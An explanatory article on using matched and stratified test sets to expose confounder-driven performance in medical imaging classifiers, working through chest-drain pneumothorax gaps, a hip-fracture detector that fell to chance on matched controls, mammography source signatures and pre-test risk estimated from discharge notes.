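# Matched-pair evaluation sets for finding subgroup performance gaps in medical imaging models, and bootstrap tests of the differences

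## How a classifier is scored, and how a confounder can inflate the score

A medical image classifier is a program that takes in an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a number for how likely it is that the image shows a particular finding. Developers judge it on a test set of images kept out of training, each labeled for whether the finding is there. A matched-pair evaluation set is a test set that pairs each image that has the finding with one that lacks it but is similar in some other respect, such as the patient's age, the scanner, or how likely the disease seemed before the scan. Researchers build such sets because sick and healthy patients usually differ in more than the disease, and a classifier can get a high score by using those other differences.

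### Thresholds, ROC curves and pairs

An image with the finding is a positive case, and an image without it is a negative case. The classifier gives each image a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Turning scores into decisions requires choosing a threshold and treating every image that scores at or above it as suspicious. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of negative cases below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

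Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a radiology example small enough to check by hand. One human reader rated CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The arithmetic is the same for a program's ratings.

| Threshold: rating of at least | Sensitivity | Specificity |
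|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 of 51 (0.94) | 33 of 58 (0.57) |
| 3 | 46 of 51 (0.90) | 39 of 58 (0.67) |
| 4 | 44 of 51 (0.86) | 45 of 58 (0.78) |
| 5 | 33 of 51 (0.65) | 56 of 58 (0.97) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, without requiring a choice of threshold.

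The area also has a second meaning, which matters more here. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. To compute it, compare every positive with every negative. Give a pair 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two tie, and 0 if the negative has the higher score, then take the average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{positives} \times \text{negatives}}$$

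The CT ratings give 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the normal scan has the higher rating in 161, and the two are tied in 310. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958, or 0.893.

A score that cannot tell the two groups apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the scores counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although the predictions would now be badly wrong. They also hold that there is no AUROC value at which a model becomes useful. The AUROC changes with the kinds of positives and negatives that go into the pairs, but the proportion of positives in the test set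 does not by itself change it.

Any such figure comes from a limited number of patients, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. For the CT reader, Hanley and McNeil calculated a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.032, which gives an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.96. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians, and found that respondents often misread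 the interval as a statement of where the true value probably lies. The width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), so halving it takes about four times as many patients. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If a hospital's sick and healthy patients differ in some way that inflates the score, adding more patients from that hospital will narrow the interval around the same inflated score.

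### Confounders and subgroups

A confounder is a variable related both to the disease label and to what the image shows. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of which scanner in a hospital took the radiograph. If one scanner serves the emergency department, its images will include more fractures than the others. A model can then use anything in the pixels that identifies the scanner to help predict a fracture, without using any information about the bone.

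*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same idea with three symbols: the images **X**, the target **y** and the confounder **z**. **z** can cause problems when it is related to both **X** and **y**, and the paper describes several. Readers may take a successful prediction as evidence about the organ when it reflects only **z**. The scan may be a waste of money, since **z** (age, say) is usually much cheaper to record. Accuracy may also collapse at another site, where the confounder and the image features are related differently.

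This definition is looser than the one in causal inference, where a confounder is normally a common cause of two things. A treatment that follows the diagnosis would not meet that stricter definition, but it counts as a confounder here because it leaves a trace in the image and is correlated with the label.

A subgroup is a defined group of patients or images, such as women, people over 80, or films from one scanner. A subgroup gap is a difference in performance between two subgroups. Most analyses use the groups that the hospital recorded, which may miss those where the classifier performs worst. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups by image features and the classifier's predictions. Some groups had an accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. Splitting the same images by 20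 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other diseases, produced no group with accuracy that low.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

The best-known case of a confounder hiding a weak subgroup concerns pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test cases for drains, and the team scored cases with and without drains separately. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94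 with a drain and 0.77 without. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the finding, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected performance on this easier group. Detecting these cases also matters less, because the patients have already been diagnosed and treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

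If both kinds of positives had been compared with the same negatives, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported value is 0.87, so the three AUROCs cannot all have been computed with the same negatives. The 0.17 gap between the subgroups is too large for this mismatch to explain away, but the mismatch is a reason to check which negatives were used for any subgroup AUROC.

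*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that pneumothoraces with chest tubes are not simply easier to see. Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad image collections) on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. For the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, with one trained layer on top of each frozen network, sensitivity ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 when a chest tube was present and from 0.44 to 0.58 when it was absent. But the models outlined these same small pneumothoraces poorly with or without a tube. If the tube cases were easier to see, they should also have been easier to outline.

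Li and colleagues describe the results without a tube as no better than random guessing. Their text calls the figures sensitivities, although one of their tables labels them AUROC. If they are sensitivities, the description is too strong, because a sensitivity of 0.5 amounts to guessing only if the model also flags half of the negatives.

We can use their patient counts to calculate the AUROC of a drain detector that has no information about the lung. Drains appear in 1,753 of the 2,379 positive images and 266 of the 2,379 negative ones. A detector that scores images 1 if they contain a drain and 0 if they don't would have a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.89. Its AUROC would be 0.81, because the AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the same images.

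Newer models show the same pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to link images with report text, and five did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that one of the six, MedCLIP, also assigned a higher confidence to pneumothorax in films without it if a drain was visible. Researchers working on remedies now use the drain as a standard test. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, used training data deliberately built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

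Drains can also produce a gap between groups that are not defined by drains, such as male and female patients. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a significant difference in pneumothorax AUROC between the sexes under the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001). Once they balanced the data by drain presence, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the sex gap. The evidence supports little more than this, because a non-significant result does not show that the remaining gap is zero.

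### A score that ignores the image

An invented example shows how much a confounder can contribute without any information from the image. Of 1,000 patients, 400 are high-risk, and 200 of them have the disease. The other 600 are low-risk, and 60 of them have it. That makes 260 positives and 740 negatives. A classifier that uses only the risk group gives every high-risk patient a score of 1 and every low-risk patient a score of 0.

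For the matched set, pair each positive with a negative from the same risk group. The 200 high-risk positives use up all 200 high-risk negatives, and the 60 low-risk positives take 60 of the 540 low-risk negatives. The AUROC still compares every positive with every negative in the set:

| Positive case | Negative case | Value of each comparison | Comparisons, all patients | Comparisons, matched set |
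|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Low-risk | 1 | 200 × 540 = 108,000 | 200 × 60 = 12,000 |
| High-risk | High-risk | ½ | 200 × 200 = 40,000 | 200 × 200 = 40,000 |
| Low-risk | Low-risk | ½ | 60 × 540 = 32,400 | 60 × 60 = 3,600 |
| Low-risk | High-risk | 0 | 60 × 200 = 12,000 | 60 × 200 = 12,000 |
| **Total comparisons** | | | 192,400 | 67,600 |
| **Total value** | | | 144,200 | 33,800 |
| **AUROC** | | | **0.749** | **0.500** |

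The score gets 0.75 on all patients, which many readers would take as a sign of a fair classifier. On the matched set it gets exactly 0.50, because the 12,000 wins and 12,000 losses cancel and all other comparisons are ties.

The AUROC falls because of the matching, not because the set is smaller or has a higher share of positives. A random draw of 260 negatives would contain about 70 high-risk and 190 low-risk patients, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. Matching does not lower the AUROC of every classifier. A classifier that flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in each risk group has an AUROC of 0.85 both on all patients and on the matched set, because its output does not depend on risk group among patients with the same disease status.

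The 0.75 correctly describes how well risk alone sorts these 1,000 people. But it is misleading as a measure of what the program gets from the scan, particularly if the doctor already knows the patient's risk.

An evaluator can account for a confounder in three common ways. The first is to split the test set by the confounder and compute the AUROC within each part, which gives 0.50 in both risk groups in this example. The second is matching, which keeps only positives and negatives that can be paired at nearly the same value of the confounder, as in the table's last column. The third is reweighting, which keeps every patient but changes how much each one counts until the confounder and label are statistically independent. In this example, a low-risk positive counts 2.6 times and a high-risk positive 0.52 times. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*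 (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) applied all three methods to a risk estimate drawn from earlier clinical notes.

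## Hip fractures: a detector that fell to chance on matched patients

Badgeley and colleagues used matched test sets to find out what a hip fracture detector was responding to, six years before the chest X-ray work of Wang and colleagues. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients, taken between 2008 and 2016 at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. Of these, 779 (about 3%) had a fracture label. They trained the detector on 17,587 images (572 with a fracture) and kept 5,970 (207 with a fracture) for testing, with no patient in both sets.

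### Reading the scanner from the X-ray

Besides the images, the team had 19 variables. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner model, the technician, the radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

To build the detector, they used Inception-v3, a neural network pretrained on everyday photographs, to turn each radiograph into 2,048 numbers. They compressed these into 10 principal components, the combinations of the numbers that vary most across the images. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, then predicted fracture from the components. The team fitted the same kind of model to predict each of the other 19 variables, after reducing each variable to two values. They split continuous variables at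 the median and, for most categorical variables, kept only the two most common values.

All 20 models did better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. The scanner model result is for telling the two most common scanners apart, which is easier than identifying one of all 12, but scanner model was still predicted far more accurately than fracture.

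A confounder also has to be related to the label. Of the 19 variables, 15 were significantly associated with fracture, and the other four were significantly associated with it on at least one scanner. The hospital variables predicted fracture at 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction (p = 0.97).

### Building the matched sets

The detector could therefore have used many confounders, but this doesn't establish that it did. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and changed the controls (the images without a fracture).

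They first needed a measure of how alike two patients are when some variables are numbers and others are categories. They used Gower's dissimilarity, which *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives in its equal-weight form as an average over the *P* variables:

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} d_{ijp}$$

For a numerical variable, *d* is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the range of that variable in the data. For a categorical variable, *d* is 0 if the two patients have the same value and 1 if they don't.

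Suppose ages in the data span 80 years and BMI spans 40 points. A woman of 80 with a fracture has a BMI of 22, a recent fall and no reported pain. One possible control is a woman of 72 with a BMI of 26 who also fell but reports pain. Her dissimilarity to the patient is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5, or 0.24. Another is a woman of 40 with a BMI of 30 who fell and reports no pain. Her dissimilarity is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 0.14, so she is the closer match despite being half the patient's age. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) also found in simulations that Gower's measure gives categorical variables much more weight than continuous ones. Most of the hospital variables are categorical, so they would have counted heavily in the fullest matching.

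In the second step, the team chose controls by greedy matching without replacement. They took the fracture cases in turn, gave each the closest control still available, and removed that control from the pool. The results of this method depend on the order of the cases. For example, if fracture patients aged 80 and 84 are matched in that order to controls aged 83 and 70, the 80-year-old gets the 83-year-old and the 84-year-old gets the 70-year-old. The age differences total 17 years, and swapping the controls would reduce this to 11. Optimal matching, which Wang and colleagues later used, avoids this problem by choosing all the pairs together. The New York procedure also had no stated limit on how dissimilar a pair could be, so a fracture image got a control even when no good one was left.

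The team built four sets this way. One had randomly drawn controls. The other three had controls matched on age and sex, on all five patient variables, or on patient and hospital variables together.

### The fall in AUROC

The table combines the results with error rates from the preprint that Badgeley and colleagues posted in 2018.

| Test set | Images without a fracture | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
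|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,763 | 2,256 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Random controls | 209 | 275 | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 198 | 252 | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Matched on patient variables | 209 | 217 | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 204 | 186 | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.74 | 0.37 |

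The fall in AUROC to 0.52 comes from which controls the team chose, not from the matched test sets' small size or their even mix of fractures and non-fractures. A test set with randomly chosen controls was just as small and had the same mix, yet the model's AUROC on it was almost the same as on the full test set.

Matching halved the detector's specificity but hardly changed its sensitivity. The 207 fracture images have the same scores in every set, and although the team picked a separate threshold for each set, all the thresholds were about 0.03. In the fully matched set, the detector flagged 128 of the 204 patients without a fracture, because patients who resembled the fracture cases in age, symptoms and scanner got similar scores.

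Badgeley and colleagues compared test sets with the unpaired version of DeLong's test, a standard method for comparing AUROCs, and found p = 0.003 for the set matched on patient variables against the random one. The unpaired version assumes two independent samples, but these sets share all 207 positives. Sharing positives usually makes two AUROCs rise and fall together, so ignoring this overlap probably overstated the uncertainty of the difference. Repeated images of the same patients have the opposite effect. The fully matched set has 411 images from only 186 people, so an interval that treats the images as independent is likely to be too narrow. Neither problem casts doubt on the drop from 0.77 to 0.52, although the correct interval around 0.52 may be wider than the published one.

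Whether this matters depends on how the detector is used. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a program acting alone may as well use patient and hospital variables, but a radiologist who already knows that the patient is old and has fallen would count those facts twice. They simulated this with a naive Bayes model, which combines evidence as if each piece were independent. Combining the image score with the patient variables this way gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model fitted to everything jointly. With the hospital variables included as well, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. Double counting therefore made performance slightly worse in the simulation, at least for ranking patients.

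### Why matching on age and sex revealed nothing

Age and sex are the obvious variables to match on, and often the only patient details in a public dataset. If the team had matched only on these, an AUROC of 0.76 would have looked like good evidence that the detector was using the appearance of the bones.

Matching balances the variables it uses, and balances others only to the extent that they correlate with those. The published counts allow a rough check with pain, which fracture patients in this dataset reported less often than other patients. Comparing the full test set with the random one suggests that about 28% of the fracture images came from patients with reported pain. The figure would be about 39% among controls matched on age and sex, which is a clear difference, and about 28% among controls matched on all patient variables.

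The symptoms were also linked to the scanner. Once the team matched on falls and pain, the odds of fracture on the two most used scanners became equal, even though the team had not yet matched on scanner. The team suggests that the hospital sends patients with different symptoms along different routes, and so to different scanners. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be a scanner effect.

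This makes it hard to attribute the drop to any one variable. Wang and colleagues describe the study as showing that performance fell to chance once factors like scanner type and manufacturer were controlled for. But the 0.52 came from matching on patient and hospital variables together, and the study had no set matched on hospital variables alone.

### A detector that kept its score

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much stronger detector, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained on images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017) reported an AUROC of 0.994 for this detector. In the repeated experiment, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls (p = 0.14).

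The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital's dataset did not include the exact scanner models, the variable that was easiest to read from the New York images.

There is a further reason not to make much of this result. When a detector is nearly perfect on the full test set, matching can't lower its AUROC very far, whatever the matching variables are. An AUROC of 0.994 means that only 0.6% of the positive-negative comparisons come out in the wrong order. Even if every one of those errors ended up in the matched set, the AUROC could not fall below this floor:

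$$\text{matched AUROC} \;\geq\; 1 - (1 - \text{full AUROC}) \times \frac{\text{all negatives}}{\text{negatives kept}}$$

Gale and colleagues' test set had 348 fractures and 2,997 non-fractures. If the matched set kept all the fractures and one control for each, the floor for the matched result is 1 − 0.006 × 2,997 / 348, or about 0.95. The same formula gives a negative number for the New York detector, so it doesn't constrain that detector's matched result.

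The Adelaide detector's AUROC of 0.994 is better evidence that it detects fractures, since a confounder could produce that score only by separating almost every fracture from almost every non-fracture. The hospital variables in New York were strong predictors, but they reached only 0.89. Results from a second hospital add further evidence. In the 2022 study, the detector had an AUROC of 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000) on 81 hip images from Stanford.

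The detector was not ready for use at a second hospital, despite its high AUROC there. At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, its sensitivity was 95.5% on Adelaide images but 75.0% on Stanford's, which would make it clinically unusable without a new threshold, according to the 2022 study. In the same study, its error rate was 2.5% overall and 50% on images with abnormal bones or joints, though the 50% comes from only six cases. A set matched on age, sex and symptoms would probably not have revealed either problem.

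### Other explanations for the New York result

Why did one hip detector rely on confounders when the other apparently had no need to? The two projects differed in almost everything:

| | New York | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Share with a fracture | 3% | about 12% |
| Image given to the network | Whole film at 299 × 299 pixels | Hip region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
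| Labels | Software reading of radiology reports | Surgical records and reports, corrected by a radiologist |
| Part trained on X-rays | Logistic regression on 10 components | Whole 172-layer network |

Badgeley and colleagues suggest that 572 training fractures may have been too few for the model to learn what a fracture looks like. They also cite work on enlarged hearts in which performance leveled off at around 200 positive examples, so 572 is not obviously too few. However, a fracture can be much harder to see than an enlarged heart.

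Image size is a more direct problem. The Adelaide films were over 3,000 pixels across. If the New York films were similar, shrinking them to 299 pixels merged roughly 100 pixels into each new one, and a thin fracture line could easily vanish. Gale and colleagues found that pretrained networks requiring smaller images lost only 0.035 AUROC on their validation data. But those networks probably received a crop of the hip, which would have preserved much more detail than a shrunken whole film.

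Compressing the radiographs to 10 components looks like the most serious limitation. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the components and explained 59% of the variation in the first. A fracture line adds little to the overall variation between radiographs, so the compression may have discarded most of the evidence of fracture before the detector was fitted. The team chose it for speed, because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one.

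The labels were also noisy. The software counted a fracture anywhere in the image, not only at the hip, and a report could cover several images, some with no visible fracture. But noise in the test labels alone can't explain the AUROC of 0.52. If the detector had an AUROC of 0.90 for visible fractures among matched patients, and scored mislabeled positives no differently from controls, about 80% of the positives would have to be mislabeled to bring the AUROC down even to 0.58, the top of the published interval. The detector also reached 0.77 with the same noisy positives and random controls.

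These weaknesses explain why the detector learned so little about fractures, but they offer no other explanation for its score of 0.78. The main finding therefore still holds for this detector, but the study doesn't show that neural networks in general detect hip fractures by relying on cues about scanners and symptoms.

The drop in performance may also be partly due to harder controls. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that, on chest X-rays, high-risk patients with and without a disease are intrinsically difficult to tell apart. Elderly people who have fallen may have worn or deformed hips that look more like fractures than younger outpatients' hips do. This could explain some of the drop, but a detector with real skill at reading fractures should still perform somewhat above chance.

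One result seems to conflict with the claim that the image contributed nothing else. Patient and hospital variables together predicted fracture at 0.87, and adding the 10 image components raised this to 0.91. The components may have held some information about fractures that the image-only score didn't reflect, and they may also have captured the patient or the scanner in more detail than the recorded variables did. The comparison isn't very stable, because the hospital variables alone scored 0.89, slightly more than with the patient variables added.

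### Mammograms in 2026

Work on mammograms has since confirmed that a network can easily tell where an image came from, even after standard image processing. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) took screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador and two public collections of biopsied cases, and cropped, oriented and normalized all the images in the same way. A simple classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network could still identify the source collection, with an average AUROC of 0.9998.

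Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also trained a detector of suspicious exams. When trained only on Newfoundland data, it had an AUROC of 0.737 on Newfoundland test images. Adding positives from one outside collection reduced this to 0.644 or 0.640, depending on the collection, and adding both reduced it to 0.620. All the negatives came from Newfoundland, so every outside training image was positive and could be classified by its source alone. They conclude that the detector shifted toward recognizing the source.

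Their own mixed test sets cast doubt on that conclusion. These sets added outside positives to the Newfoundland images, while all the negatives still came from Newfoundland. A detector that had learned to treat outside images as positive should have ranked nearly all of the added cases above the negatives and scored very well, but the AUROCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. The outside cases may instead have done harm because obvious, biopsied lesions are poor examples of what screening has to find. As with the New York scanners, being able to read the origin from the image doesn't show that the detector used it.

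A confounder of this kind can also exist within a single collection. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tried to predict the diagnosis from information that should be unrelated to it. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent related to such checks. One part of the Chinese Mammography Database is 51% malignant and the other 98%, so predicting malignancy from the part alone gives an AUROC of 0.775. The team then restricted the data to the first part, which passed their checks on image size and texture. Later they tried the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.993. An image classifier isn't given that number, and they did not test whether anything in the images correlates with it. But something similar happened in New York, where the test set matched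 on age and sex had also seemed free of confounders until the team checked more variables.

Their most extreme case is a Saudi collection, KAU-BCMD, in which no image that radiologists rated suspicious has the same dimensions as any image they rated negative. In the copy that Toufah and colleagues first examined, width and height alone separated the two groups perfectly. With every image resized to the same dimensions, four simple texture measurements still gave an AUROC of 0.86. Matching couldn't solve the problem either, because it requires positives and negatives that share the confounder's value. When they kept only the small images, the negatives were still 0.48 megapixels and the positives 0.27 or less, and the AUROC remained 1.00.

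## Chest X-rays: estimating prior risk from earlier notes

Badgeley and colleagues had to decide which variables to match on, and their result depended heavily on that choice. Wang and colleagues replaced these variables with a single number for each image and finding. This number is the pre-test probability, the estimated chance that the finding is present given what was known before the X-ray. They estimated it from the discharge summaries of the patient's earlier hospital stays, which record the patient's history, treatment and test results.

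### The patients and their notes

The images come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To build it, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*) listed everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. This gave 377,110 images from 65,379 patients. A linked database, MIMIC-IV, holds hospital records, including the discharge summaries.

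Wang and colleagues kept only images from patients with an earlier admission and a summary of it, which left 209,300 images. For each image, they used every summary from admissions that had ended before the X-ray, and nothing from the current admission. Doctors write the summary of the current stay after the X-ray and often mention what it showed, so including it would let the X-ray's findings influence the estimate of prior risk.

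The rule also removes information a doctor would legitimately have beforehand. Someone who comes in with fever and a cough gets the same estimated risk of pneumonia as if they had come in with a broken ankle. For a patient who has been on the ward for a week, the estimate ignores all the X-rays from that week. The estimate is therefore based only on past history and is usually cruder than the doctor's.

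The labels come from the CheXpert labeler, a program that reads the radiologist's report on each X-ray and fills in 14 labels. Wang and colleagues dropped the label "No Finding" and studied the other 13. They counted a finding as negative unless the program had marked it positive, so uncertain or unmentioned findings became negatives.

They then divided the patients at random, 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which put 20,770 images in the test set. They kept all of a patient's images and notes in the same set, because otherwise a text classifier could have learned to recognize individual patients from their notes and repeat their labels from training.

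The team trained the image classifier under study, a widely used type of neural network called DenseNet121, on the same split. Its AUROC averaged 0.803 over the 13 findings. For the 11 findings with a published comparison, its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than that of the model whose training method the team had followed.

### From text to a probability

Wang and colleagues tried six language models for converting the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar content. The summaries were often too long for the models, so the team split them into chunks, embedded each chunk and averaged the results. They also averaged the embeddings across each patient's earlier summaries, so a summary from last month counted no more than one from years before.

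A second program, a classifier, then predicted each finding from the embedding. The team tried ten standard classifiers with various settings and compared them by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training and validation patients into five parts, fitted on four and scored on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for scoring once. For each finding, they kept the combination of language model, classifier and settings with the highest average AUROC. They chose Mistral, the largest of the six language models, for 12 of the 13 findings. The results suggest that the team did not use the test set to choose. For "pleural other", for instance, they kept Mistral, with a test AUROC of 0.654, although another model reached 0.682.

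Many classifiers produce a score *s* that ranks patients but is not a probability. Platt scaling converts it with an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted so that the probabilities match known labels as closely as possible. If *a* is positive, the patients stay in the same order.

The table shows how well the notes alone predicted the label of the later X-ray. The Brier skill score in the fourth column measures the quality of the predicted probabilities.

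| Finding | Share of images | AUROC from notes alone | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 3.1% | 0.765 | 0.038 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.2% | 0.751 | 0.079 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 23.0% | 0.745 | 0.132 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.3% | 0.712 | 0.033 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 19.0% | 0.701 | 0.075 |
| Support devices | 22.0% | 0.682 | 0.074 |
| Fracture | 1.8% | 0.676 | −0.005 |
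| Pleural other | 1.1% | 0.654 | 0.008 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or pus) | 4.0% | 0.633 | 0.007 |
| Lung opacity | 21.5% | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 18.1% | 0.623 | 0.027 |
| Pneumonia | 7.4% | 0.592 | 0.007 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened center of the chest) | 2.6% | 0.566 | 0.001 |

The ranking makes medical sense. Cancer and heart failure last for years, so earlier notes help predict lung lesions and edema. Pneumonia is usually temporary, and its AUROC is only 0.592.

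Wang and colleagues also fitted simpler classifiers to word counts to find out which words matter, since embeddings do not show this. These did almost as well, with AUROCs from 0.550 to 0.759. The most important words included references to earlier treatment as well as earlier disease. For lung lesions, they included "metastatic", "tumor" and "nsclc" (non-small-cell lung cancer). For edema, they included "chf" (congestive heart failure) and "lasix" and "furosemide", two names for the drug used to remove the fluid. "Tube" was among the top ten words for six findings, including pneumothorax, where "pigtail", a kind of drain, also appeared.

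Some of the words look like noise. The list for fracture includes "rib" and "clavicle", but also "completing" and "0945pm". The list for "pleural other" includes "crohns", "hearing" and the antidepressant "paroxetine". Wang and colleagues write that clinically meaningful words appeared in the top ten for every finding. That is hard to accept for "pleural other", on which the word-count classifier reached only 0.577.

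The notes also contain more information than the chosen classifiers extracted. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 0.800 for lung lesions and 0.737 for fractures, compared with 0.765 and 0.676 for the chosen classifiers. The team reported these results but did not use them for the pre-test probability. Two patients with the same estimated risk may therefore still differ in ways recorded in their notes.

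### Are the probabilities right?

Predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 20% of the images given a 20% risk of edema should show edema. Wang and colleagues measured this by sorting the test images by predicted probability, dividing them into equally large bins, and averaging the absolute gap between the predicted and actual share of positives. The average gap was between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points.

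That sounds excellent, but small gaps come easily when a finding is rare. Only 1.1% of images are positive for "pleural other", so a program that gave everyone a risk of 1.1% would also have small gaps, even though it couldn't tell any two patients apart. The Brier skill score is a stricter measure. The Brier score (BS) is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and the skill score compares it with the score from giving everyone the average risk:

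$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS of the classifier}}{\text{BS of the average risk}}$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0 means no improvement. Pleural effusion has the highest value, 0.132. Five findings are below 0.01, and fracture is slightly negative, so for these the individual probabilities are hardly better than the average.

This is a minor problem for splitting patients into risk groups, because only the order matters. It is a bigger problem for reweighting, which divides by the estimated probability. A positive case with an estimated risk of 2% and a true risk of 4% would count twice as much as it should.

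### Results by risk group

For each finding, Wang and colleagues sorted the test images by pre-test probability and divided them into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, with about 5,200 images in each quarter. They then calculated the image classifier's AUROC within each group and used bootstrap intervals to test the difference between the lowest and highest quarters.

| Finding | Lowest 25% | Middle 50% | Highest 25% | Significant difference |
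|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.738 | Yes |
| Edema | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.812 | Yes |
| Lung opacity | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.692 | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.728 | Yes |
| Consolidation | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.778 | Yes |
| Pleural effusion | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.876 | Yes |
| Support devices | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 | Yes |
| Pleural other | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.759 | No |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.658 | No |
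| Lung lesion | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.695 | No |
| Pneumothorax | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.842 | No |
| Pneumonia | 0.708 | 0.697 | 0.693 | No |
| Fracture | 0.628 | 0.681 | 0.660 | No |

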